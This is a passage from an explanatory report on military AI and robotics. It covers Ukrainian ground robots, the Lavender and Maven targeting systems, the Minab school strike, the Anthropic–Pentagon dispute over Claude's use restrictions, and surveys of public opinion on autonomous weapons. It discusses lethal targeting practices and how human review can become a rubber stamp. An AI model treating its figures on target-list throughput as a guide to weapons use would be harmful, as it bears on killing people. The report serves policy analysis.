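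Commanders accept these losses because they would otherwise lose people. In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical battalion lost six robots trying to reach one badly wounded soldier, The Insider reports. A seventh robot, with an armoured capsule, brought him out 33 days after his injury. It drove 37 of its 64 km on a wheel damaged by a mine.

### The position held for 45 days

The Droid's 45-day defence of a road junction is the best-known combat mission, but accounts conflict on when it happened. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) cites the corps spokesperson, who dated it to the summer of 2025. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* puts it in December, but also says the company operating the robot was created only in September. Kyiv Post cites a Ukrainian news report of 15 November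 that placed it in late October and early November. Autumn fits best, because a 45-day mission that was over by 15 November must have begun by about 1 October. The army released its video in December.

The robot also may not always have been there. The company's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Business Insider that it served at several positions and left every two days for maintenance, which took four hours at first and later two. According to The Insider, operators sent it out each morning and brought it back each evening. If so, something else must have guarded the junction at night, perhaps the drones overhead.

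All of these accounts originate with the unit or its corps. They support the claim that a remotely operated gun performed many of the tasks of an infantry post for six weeks, but they do not show that a robot can hold ground by itself, because drones found the targets, an operator fired, and a crew about 4 km from the front kept the gun loaded.

### How much the robots do by themselves

People still do most of the driving. The commander of Ukraine's Khartiia corps said that each robot needs one operator, according to Delo.ua's *Работы обеспечивают 80% логистики на нашем участке фронта*. Some robots need more than one person. DW watched a brigade send out a supply robot whose driver was 40 km away, while someone at another post flew a scout drone alongside it. Both arrangements use far more people per robot than the theoretical case in which one person supervises 31 water carriers.

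The most detailed example of self-driving comes from Khartiia's Lava regiment. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports that one robot first scanned the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to make a three-dimensional map. A second robot then followed the map on a supply run, using cameras to recognise the road and obstacles. An operator drove 1.4 km of the 20 km route.

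Several headlines wrongly described this as a mission without human intervention. The result also depended on a route that soldiers had mapped beforehand. InternetUA reports that the software can manage only 20–30% of typical routes on average, because of difficult terrain and obstacles. The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore makes a rival claim to a world first, for robots that AI drove on a 17-hour front-line route. But *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports that the company had earlier called its first such combat mission only "maybe" the world's first.

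Self-driving helps when a robot loses its link to its operator. The Insider reports that Russian units lost access to unregistered Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026 and mostly went back to radio. Some operators then had to stay near their robots, which defeated the purpose of having them.

There is less evidence about what software does in armed robots. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska said in the same report that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because civilians still live in combat areas. A representative of Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology agency, told Asia Times that "AI-enabled" ground robots already provide fire support and shoot at Shahed drones. The software might steer the vehicle, keep a gun on a target or choose the target.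 Only choosing the target would conflict with the official position.

### Turning a carrier into a gun platform

The THeMIS, a ground robot made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, can be fitted to carry supplies or weapons. The flat deck between its two track units can hold cargo, a stretcher, or a remote weapon station, which is a mounted gun or missile launcher with cameras that an operator aims and fires from a screen. Estonian troops used a THeMIS to carry supplies in Mali in 2019. A photograph in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming battlefield platforms* shows one carrying a wounded fighter during field tests by the Hospitallers, a Ukrainian medical battalion. Milrem also sells the vehicle as a combat robot. Because the chassis is the same, an order for unarmed vehicles is weak evidence of how an army will use them later.

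Other ground robots also carry either supplies or weapons. According to The Insider, Russia's Kuryer came in a cargo version and a combat version with a machine gun or grenade launcher, and later versions jam radio signals, lay mines or produce smoke. Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian association of arms manufacturers, told UNITED24 Media that soldiers now mount radar, mortars and even missiles on ground robots, depending on the mission.

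The same robot can do different jobs without new equipment. Ukraine's Termit carries water, fuel and ammunition to the front, and Tencore's chief executive told The Insider that one Termit had also laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before the Russians destroyed it. In March 2026, a Sirko-S1 robot was returning from a supply run when its operators came across a wounded soldier and used it to take him to an evacuation point.

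### The Dallas bomb robot

Police in Dallas, Texas, turned a bomb-disposal robot into a weapon in 2016. On 7 July a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers during a protest march, then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers placed about half a kilogram of plastic explosive on the robot's arm, drove the robot close to him and set off the charge, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

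Police commanders chose the target, approved the plan and controlled the detonation. The police chief, David Brown, said that the other options would have put officers in grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. The case shows that a rule for robots fitted with weapons can fail to cover a bomb-disposal robot, because the officers needed no gun mount or new software to use it as a weapon. It does not show that robots need more human approval, since humans were in control throughout.

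California requires police forces to get local approval for military-style equipment, including robots, which led San Francisco's supervisors to discuss how the city's police could use theirs. In November 2022 the supervisors voted to let senior officers authorise the use of robots carrying explosives against people in extreme circumstances. A week later, after protests, they reversed the decision, so the police could keep their robots but not use them to kill.

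### The pledge not to arm general-purpose robots

In October 2022 six robotics companies, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that controls them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review, where possible, what customers planned to do with the robots. The letter set up no inspections or penalties, and the companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

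Companies outside the pledge were already arming robots. At a US Army trade show in October 2021, Ghost Robotics had displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle made by the company Sword. The US Army tested rifle-carrying four-legged robots in 2024, including as a defence against drones. At the Zhuhai air show that November, a Chinese state arms manufacturer exhibited "robot wolves", some of them armed.

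The six companies appear to have followed the wording of the pledge, but it has not kept weapons off their products. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Outside observers identified it as a Unitree model, though Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. Both claims could be true if the army bought the robot through a dealer. Manufacturers can refuse orders, but they have little control over robots that others resell and modify.

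The pledge's wording is broad enough to include humanoid robots, which Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree make. Figure, an American company that did not sign, has separately promised to keep its humanoids out of military roles. Foundation, another American company, wants to sell to the military. It reportedly sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine for trials early in 2026, and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has spoken openly about humanoids carrying weapons. A humanoid would make the equipment test even harder to apply, because a robot with capable hands could pick up a rifle made for a person and put it down again.

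### Payload, chassis or mission

Official oversight has mostly depended on what a robot carries. The Pentagon's directive leaves out unarmed platforms, and Ukraine approves armed versions of a robot separately. Business Insider reported in January 2026 that the government had just approved two versions of the Droid with grenade launchers for military use. This approach covers weapons fitted at the factory. It is less likely to cover explosives that soldiers load at the front, and it does not cover unarmed scouts. The Insider reports that near Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian robot spotted a Russian column in fog and relayed its coordinates to drone pilots, who destroyed it.

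Ukrainian tax law, like the manufacturers' pledge, classifies a ground robot by its chassis rather than by what it carries. An exemption from value-added tax for ground robots expired at the start of 2026, and arms manufacturers complained that the law had no specific definition of such machines, according to LB.ua. Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that parliament restored the exemption in May. Treating all ground robots alike makes sense for a tax break meant to get more of them to the front, but it does nothing to control the use of force.

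Ukraine already tracks ground robots by mission, though it does so to plan operations and reward units. Soldiers log each successful mission in DELTA, the military's battlefield software, to claim e-points. The same records could show when a supply robot started to carry explosives. For oversight, they would also have to include failed missions, the name of the person who authorised each strike and what that person could see. Units would still be reporting on themselves, so someone outside the unit would need to check a sample of entries against video of the missions.

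Mission records could also show when one operator starts managing several robots, which inspecting the payload or chassis would miss. Lava wants its operators to become "dispatchers" who work this way, and it plans to extend the technology from supply runs to combat. A person might still have to approve every shot from a gun robot, but would have less time to look at each target.

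## Targeting software that recommends while people approve

An officer working through a long list of proposed targets has little time for each one, like an operator with several robots. Such lists increasingly come from decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. This software has no weapon and a person approves each attack, so by the usual categories it is a support system with a human in the loop, but it can still strongly influence whom an army kills.

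### How a list shapes an attack

The software gathers data, such as drone video, phone records and old intelligence files. It scores possible targets by how closely they match a target description and shows the highest-scoring ones to a person. Suppose it scores 1,000 buildings and an officer has time to look at 50. The officer can reject any of the 50 but never considers the other 950. If the software leaves out a report that one of the 50 is now a clinic, the officer may approve a strike on it without knowing there was anything to check.

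If commanders lower the cut-off score, the list grows, and the extra names are weaker matches. Reviewers then have more mistakes to find and less time to check each name, and automation bias makes them less likely to look. An army can greatly expand a bombing campaign this way without changing its rule that a human approves every strike.

Armies want this software mainly because it saves time and staff. CSET reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, so that 20 people could do work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison measures how quickly a team can produce targets, but not whether 20 people notice as many mistakes as 2,000 did.

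### Lavender

The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to identify people to bomb in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University. The article does not name them, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said.

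By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of the supposed characteristics of a militant they had. People with high scores were listed as potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Israeli intelligence knew that the system was right only about 90% of the time.

Early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt the list without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source described the human reviewers as often only a "rubber stamp". The source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

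The Israeli military denies that the software makes the decisions. It confirmed that intelligence officers use AI but said the data is only advisory and humans make the key choices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists. Both sides could be literally correct, because an officer who confirms that a target is male and approves the bombing has made a decision. They disagree about how much thought went into it, and the military has not published records that would settle this.

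If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. If reviewers caught one mistake in five, they would have removed 740 names and left 2,960. Nobody has published a measured rate, and the real one may have been lower, because someone who checks only that the target is male can catch only the mistakes that involve women.

The 2,960 would be people wrongly approved as targets. The number of deaths could differ, because Israeli forces did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a real militant could also kill relatives and neighbours. The 10% depends on who counts as a militant, and according to Fortune, the data behind the system included some civil defence workers.

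The length of the list does not fully explain the short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Thirty people could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same period. The software kept adding names and intelligence officers had other work, but there seems to have been time for a longer check. The officers told +972 that they kept the checks short partly because most people on the list were of low importance.

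### American targeting in the Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later said the campaign had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days, according to a Breaking Defense report that Fudan University cites.

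That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. People may have had longer than four minutes to review each target, because many teams could work at once and planners may have prepared some targets before the war. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not known how many of those suggestions people rejected.

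Officials describe the human role in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. In testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026) said that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These statements would be accurate whether officers studied each proposal carefully or approved it in 20 seconds. The Pentagon could help outsiders judge how careful the reviews are by publishing how long they take, how many proposals reviewers reject and how often reviewers catch errors that testers have planted.

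In June the Department of War announced further tools in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network connects military users with AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. MeriTalk reports that the agents will analyse operational data, recommend courses of action and speed up work that people now coordinate by hand. Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

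The network's planned scope goes beyond recommendations. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) said the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the kill chain includes the attack itself. In the same memo, the department told staff to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not do quite what people intend. By contrast, the April targeting doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, according to Bloomberg. Agents that only recommend are decision support, but they would be part of an autonomous weapon system if they could order weapons to fire without approval.

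### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Bloomberg estimates that it killed 120 children, while Klare puts the death toll at more than 170 people, most of them students.

A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, according to people who spoke to The New York Times (2026). The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it, which American forces were attacking. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

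Later reports describe missed chances to correct it. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In July the government had still not released the investigation's findings.

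No public evidence establishes that AI caused the strike or made it more likely. It is not known whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it or handled its coordinates, or whether people checked less carefully because of the software. Maven's use in the wider campaign does not show that it had a role in this attack.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI sped up its use in decisions and left less opportunity to verify it. This is plausible given the pace of the campaign, but it is also plausible that someone simply failed to update a file. To show which happened, the investigators would have to publish the target's history, from its first database entry to final approval.

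Better software might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Connected systems could also have shown the analyst's note to the officers who approved the target. The legal duty to verify a target is the same with or without AI. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

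### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Claude was in use on classified networks, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over how the military could use it. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

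*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reasons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He objected to the present technology and the lack of safeguards, but thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence and offered to help with research on making them reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

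The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. The January strategy, which Hegseth signed, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

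Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March.

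In a Pentagon memo quoted in the court order, Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation on the grounds that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations, had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and had become hostile in the press. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that the company wanted any part in operational decisions and said that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A ban on a category of use doesn't give the company a veto over particular operations, but requiring the Pentagon to call for exceptions would come close to one, if Michael's account is right.

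Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that the Pentagon had designated it under two separate laws, which is why two courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the first law allowed. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it.

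On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

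The second designation therefore remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

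The Washington Times (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI. Seventeen former national security officials have warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

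The dispute hardly affected decision support. Amodei's February statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses of Claude that Anthropic supported. The ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves does not cover suggesting targets for people to approve, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran war, and a complete victory for Anthropic would not change that. The company also cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would struggle to tell whether officers were reviewing the suggestions before approving them.

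### Should rules on autonomous weapons cover recommendations?

Some proposals would apply one standard of human control to both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, suggests "mindful" control as a standard for all military AI, under which the user would have to be attentive and reach a deliberate judgment. The software could enforce some of this, for example by making the user confirm from other sources that no civilians are nearby before approving an attack.

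The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would also apply the same requirements to military AI as to autonomous weapons. The House committee's version would instead require the Pentagon to update its own policy, leaving the department more discretion, the Arms Control Association reports.

Lavender is the best argument for including decision support. Rules on autonomous weapons would apply to a drone that picks one tank by itself, but not to software that picks thousands of people if a person approves each name. The contribution test described earlier would count both as part of an attack.

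One objection is that such rules would cover nearly all military software. A weather forecast can affect the choice of bomb, and a fuel planner can affect which aircraft reach a target. The Pentagon's January strategy aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. If every such tool needed the senior review that some autonomous weapons require, officials would be overwhelmed and might approve most tools without much thought.

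This is a good argument against regulating all decision support, but not against a rule limited to software that proposes or ranks particular people, objects or places for attack.

| Software | Would the narrower rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weather forecast or fuel planner | No |
| Map of known enemy positions | No, unless it recommends which to attack |
| Image software that labels vehicles | Yes, if its labels put vehicles on a target list |
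| Lavender | Yes |
| Chatbot that summarises intelligence reports | Only when someone uses it to propose targets |
| Database of old coordinates | No |

The last two rows are the hardest. A summary that leaves out that a barracks is now a school can be as dangerous as a bad recommendation. At Minab, the known error was in old data, and a rule on AI recommendations might not have covered it. Whether or not they use AI, armies could separately show when someone last verified each target and require a new check if that was too long ago.

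A rule for targeting software would also have to require more than human approval, which Lavender's users already gave. Besides the minimum review times and independent evidence discussed earlier, it could make armies measure how many errors reviewers catch. Longer reviews need not require many more people. Spending ten minutes on each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have taken about seven people working eight hours a day for the 38 days, and spending two hours on each would have taken about 86. A mobile missile launcher might escape during a two-hour review, but a building will still be there. But the extra time would be wasted if reviewers saw only the same outdated record.

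## What surveys find

Governments are more likely to adopt a rule on armed robots, and to keep it in wartime, if the public wants one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence of public opinion. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, ending just after the Iran war began. It left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

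### Six military uses of AI

Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"), with 4 as the midpoint. Three uses involve lethal force and three do not. Each group is ordered by how much of the decision the AI takes over, from least to most. The last column of the table is the simple average of the nine national means.

| What the AI does | Category in the study | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
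|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
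| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

People in every country rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, but the distinction they drew was slight. Across the nine countries, finding targets for air strikes scored only 0.05 points lower than controlling jamming drones. The largest drop, about 0.4 points, was between suggesting an attack and carrying one out without a human. Britain was the only country where this last use scored below the midpoint.

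The public therefore seems to object mainly to machines that kill unsupervised, and much less to software that helps an army kill. That view is consistent with requiring a person to authorise force, but the surveys show little sign of public demand for strict rules on software that proposes targets, such as Lavender.

The survey only partly tests the line between armed and support robots. Each category has a single example, and none is a vehicle that carries supplies or casualties. In the lethal "human in the loop" example, the AI only makes suggestions, so no question covers a robot that fires after an operator approves the shot. The autonomous weapon is a "defence system", which may sound more acceptable than a robot sent to hunt soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to matter more for an offensive weapon.

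### The role of general attitudes to AI

People's general view of AI was the best predictor of their answers. Each point on a seven-point scale of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six military uses, after adjustment for the other attitudes and for age, gender and education. By that estimate, two people three points apart on that scale would differ by 1.35 points in their support, well over the 0.76-point gap between the most and least accepted uses in the table. Willingness to use military force was the second-best predictor, at 0.17 points.

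Jungherr and colleagues found almost no relationship between moral opposition to lethal autonomy and support for the six uses taken together (−0.01). The relationship was stronger when they analysed the autonomous weapon alone, which they had not planned to do. People one standard deviation more opposed in principle rated that weapon about 0.17 points lower, while those one standard deviation more positive about AI rated it about 0.74 points higher.

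Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military use. Some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. Another possible explanation is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right, or that liking AI causes people to accept it in war.

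Support varied modestly between countries. The average for the six uses ranged from 4.61 in Britain to 5.39 in China, and differences between countries explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. Controlling for attitudes such as optimism about AI removed nearly half of that. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive.

The averages may overstate acceptance because they leave out people who answered "cannot assess" to all six questions, and these people tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle. Their share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

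### Polls commissioned by campaigners

Earlier polls found clearer opposition. Ipsos surveyed 20,505 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots between November 2020 and January 2021. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) reports that 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. Opposition had been 56% in January 2017 and 61% in late 2018 (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, 2019). Support in the 2018 round was highest in India, at 50%.

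Stop Killer Robots published the later poll's results by country, and they do not match the 2026 ratings well. In the poll, 66% of respondents in Spain opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 56% in Britain. Yet in 2026, Spanish respondents gave the autonomous weapon 4.87 out of 7, the highest rating in Europe, and British respondents gave it the lowest. Opinion may have changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the questions also differed. The Ipsos question, reproduced in Human Rights Watch (2021), stated that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications" and that the weapons would select and attack targets "without human intervention". It mentioned no purpose or benefit. The 2026 question described a defensive task and did not mention morality.

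### When opposition weakens

Michael Horowitz tested how context affects support for autonomous weapons in an experiment published in 2016. Without added context, 48% of his American respondents opposed them and 38% supported them. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, support reached 61% when the question presented the weapons as protecting US troops and as more effective than the alternatives. Support was 41% when the question presented them as offensive and no more effective.

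Public support for autonomous weapons also depends on what rivals do. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a student newspaper's report, quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries are already developing and deploying such weapons. A 2025 Gallup survey found a similar but smaller effect. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%, but 53% were in favour if other nations developed them first. Axios' headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), names China, but Gallup's summary refers only to other nations.

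Opposition stays higher when people consider a ban that would bind every country. The University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and the best arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had reviewed. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The figure had been 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty at almost equal rates. The Gallup and Maryland results are compatible if many Americans would give up these weapons only when their rivals do too.

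Some opposition to autonomous weapons may be to weapons in general rather than to autonomy. Comparing autonomous weapons with remotely controlled ones helps separate the two. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2015 poll in which 71% wanted their own country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. But a 2024 survey in Japan found no significant preference for remote control.

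*Algorithmic Aversion* reports an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants imagined a United Nations mission against insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a drone whose pilot picks the target and one whose software does. With no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when the researchers said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when the piloted drone was slightly more likely to do so. These changes imply that roughly 13% and then 60% chose the autonomous drone. A larger safety advantage had no significant further effect, so a sizeable minority still preferred the human pilot.

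The same article cites the 2020–21 Ipsos poll, in which 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might fail technically. In the experiment, however, information about errors changed people's views most, while a promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths had no significant effect. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity, the basis of Heyns's case against these weapons, increased opposition. People may describe their objection as moral and still drop it if they believe that the machine would kill fewer civilians.

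### Soldiers and AI researchers

*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), a US survey, found that military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the forces opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, even though the weapons might keep soldiers out of danger. Opposition was highest among troops on active duty. The survey predates the drone war in Ukraine, and soldiers who have since watched small drones attack people may now be more or less opposed.

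The 2025 study of West Point cadets did not test whether they wanted a person to authorise force. *Algorithmic Aversion* mentions surveys suggesting that AI researchers are also averse to autonomous weapons, but it gives no figures to compare with the public's.

### The Martens clause

Public opinion may have some legal weight through the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899 and reappeared in the 1977 Additional Protocols. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people in war under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience".

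Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. Many campaigners read it as prohibiting any weapon that the public conscience rejects, even without a new treaty. On a narrower reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does, and public revulsion cannot outlaw a weapon by itself. The clause's political influence is easier to establish. According to *Algorithmic Aversion*, considerations of public conscience have driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons.

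Even on the campaigners' reading of the clause, someone has to find out what the public conscience is. Horowitz had concluded that it was "too early" to say that autonomous weapons violated the clause, because opposition depended so much on context. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2016) objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* that he had mostly given respondents reasons to support the weapons. He had not told any of them that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Carpenter also distinguished conscience from opinion. Some people will support torture if a question assumes that it will stop a bomb, but this does not show that they have no moral objection to torture.

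Carpenter's own survey asked people how they felt and then asked them to explain why in their own words. Supporters mostly wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. Carpenter takes the clause to refer to moral reasons like the opponents'.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had also told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He argued that most people know little about the subject, so an unprompted answer may be a passing reaction, and that governments and campaigners will frame the issue for them in any real debate. He added that weighing consequences can itself be a moral judgment.

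Carpenter is right that a test using mainly favourable information cannot show how firm opposition is. The later Maryland survey avoids this fault and still found a large majority for a ban, which strengthens the campaigners' case in the United States. But Horowitz's caution is reasonable for a clause meant to represent humanity as a whole, because even a steady American majority would not show what humanity as a whole thinks. In the 2026 survey, people in eight of nine countries rated an autonomous weapon above the midpoint.

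### Question wording and the limits of opinion

Two American polls from early 2026 show how much answers depend on the exact question. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), for a technology think tank, asked separately about researching AI-controlled weapons and deploying them. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for an advocacy group, asked about letting weapons decide by themselves to take a life. The table lists both with the other polls of Americans.

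| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 55% opposed |
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% in favour |
| Gallup, 2025 | The same, if other nations develop them first | 53% in favour |
| CISSM, 2025 | Working for a treaty ban, after hearing both sides | 74% in favour |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Researching or deploying AI-controlled weapons | 49% for research only, 21% for deployment |
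| ARI, March 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone to kill | 29% in favour, 57% opposed |
| Jungherr and colleagues, 2026 | A defence system that destroys enemy units by itself | 4.31 out of 7 |

A government could accurately cite Gallup's 53%, while a campaigner could just as accurately cite CISSM's 74%. Morning Consult's result suggests that some people who support "developing" a weapon may never want an army to use it.

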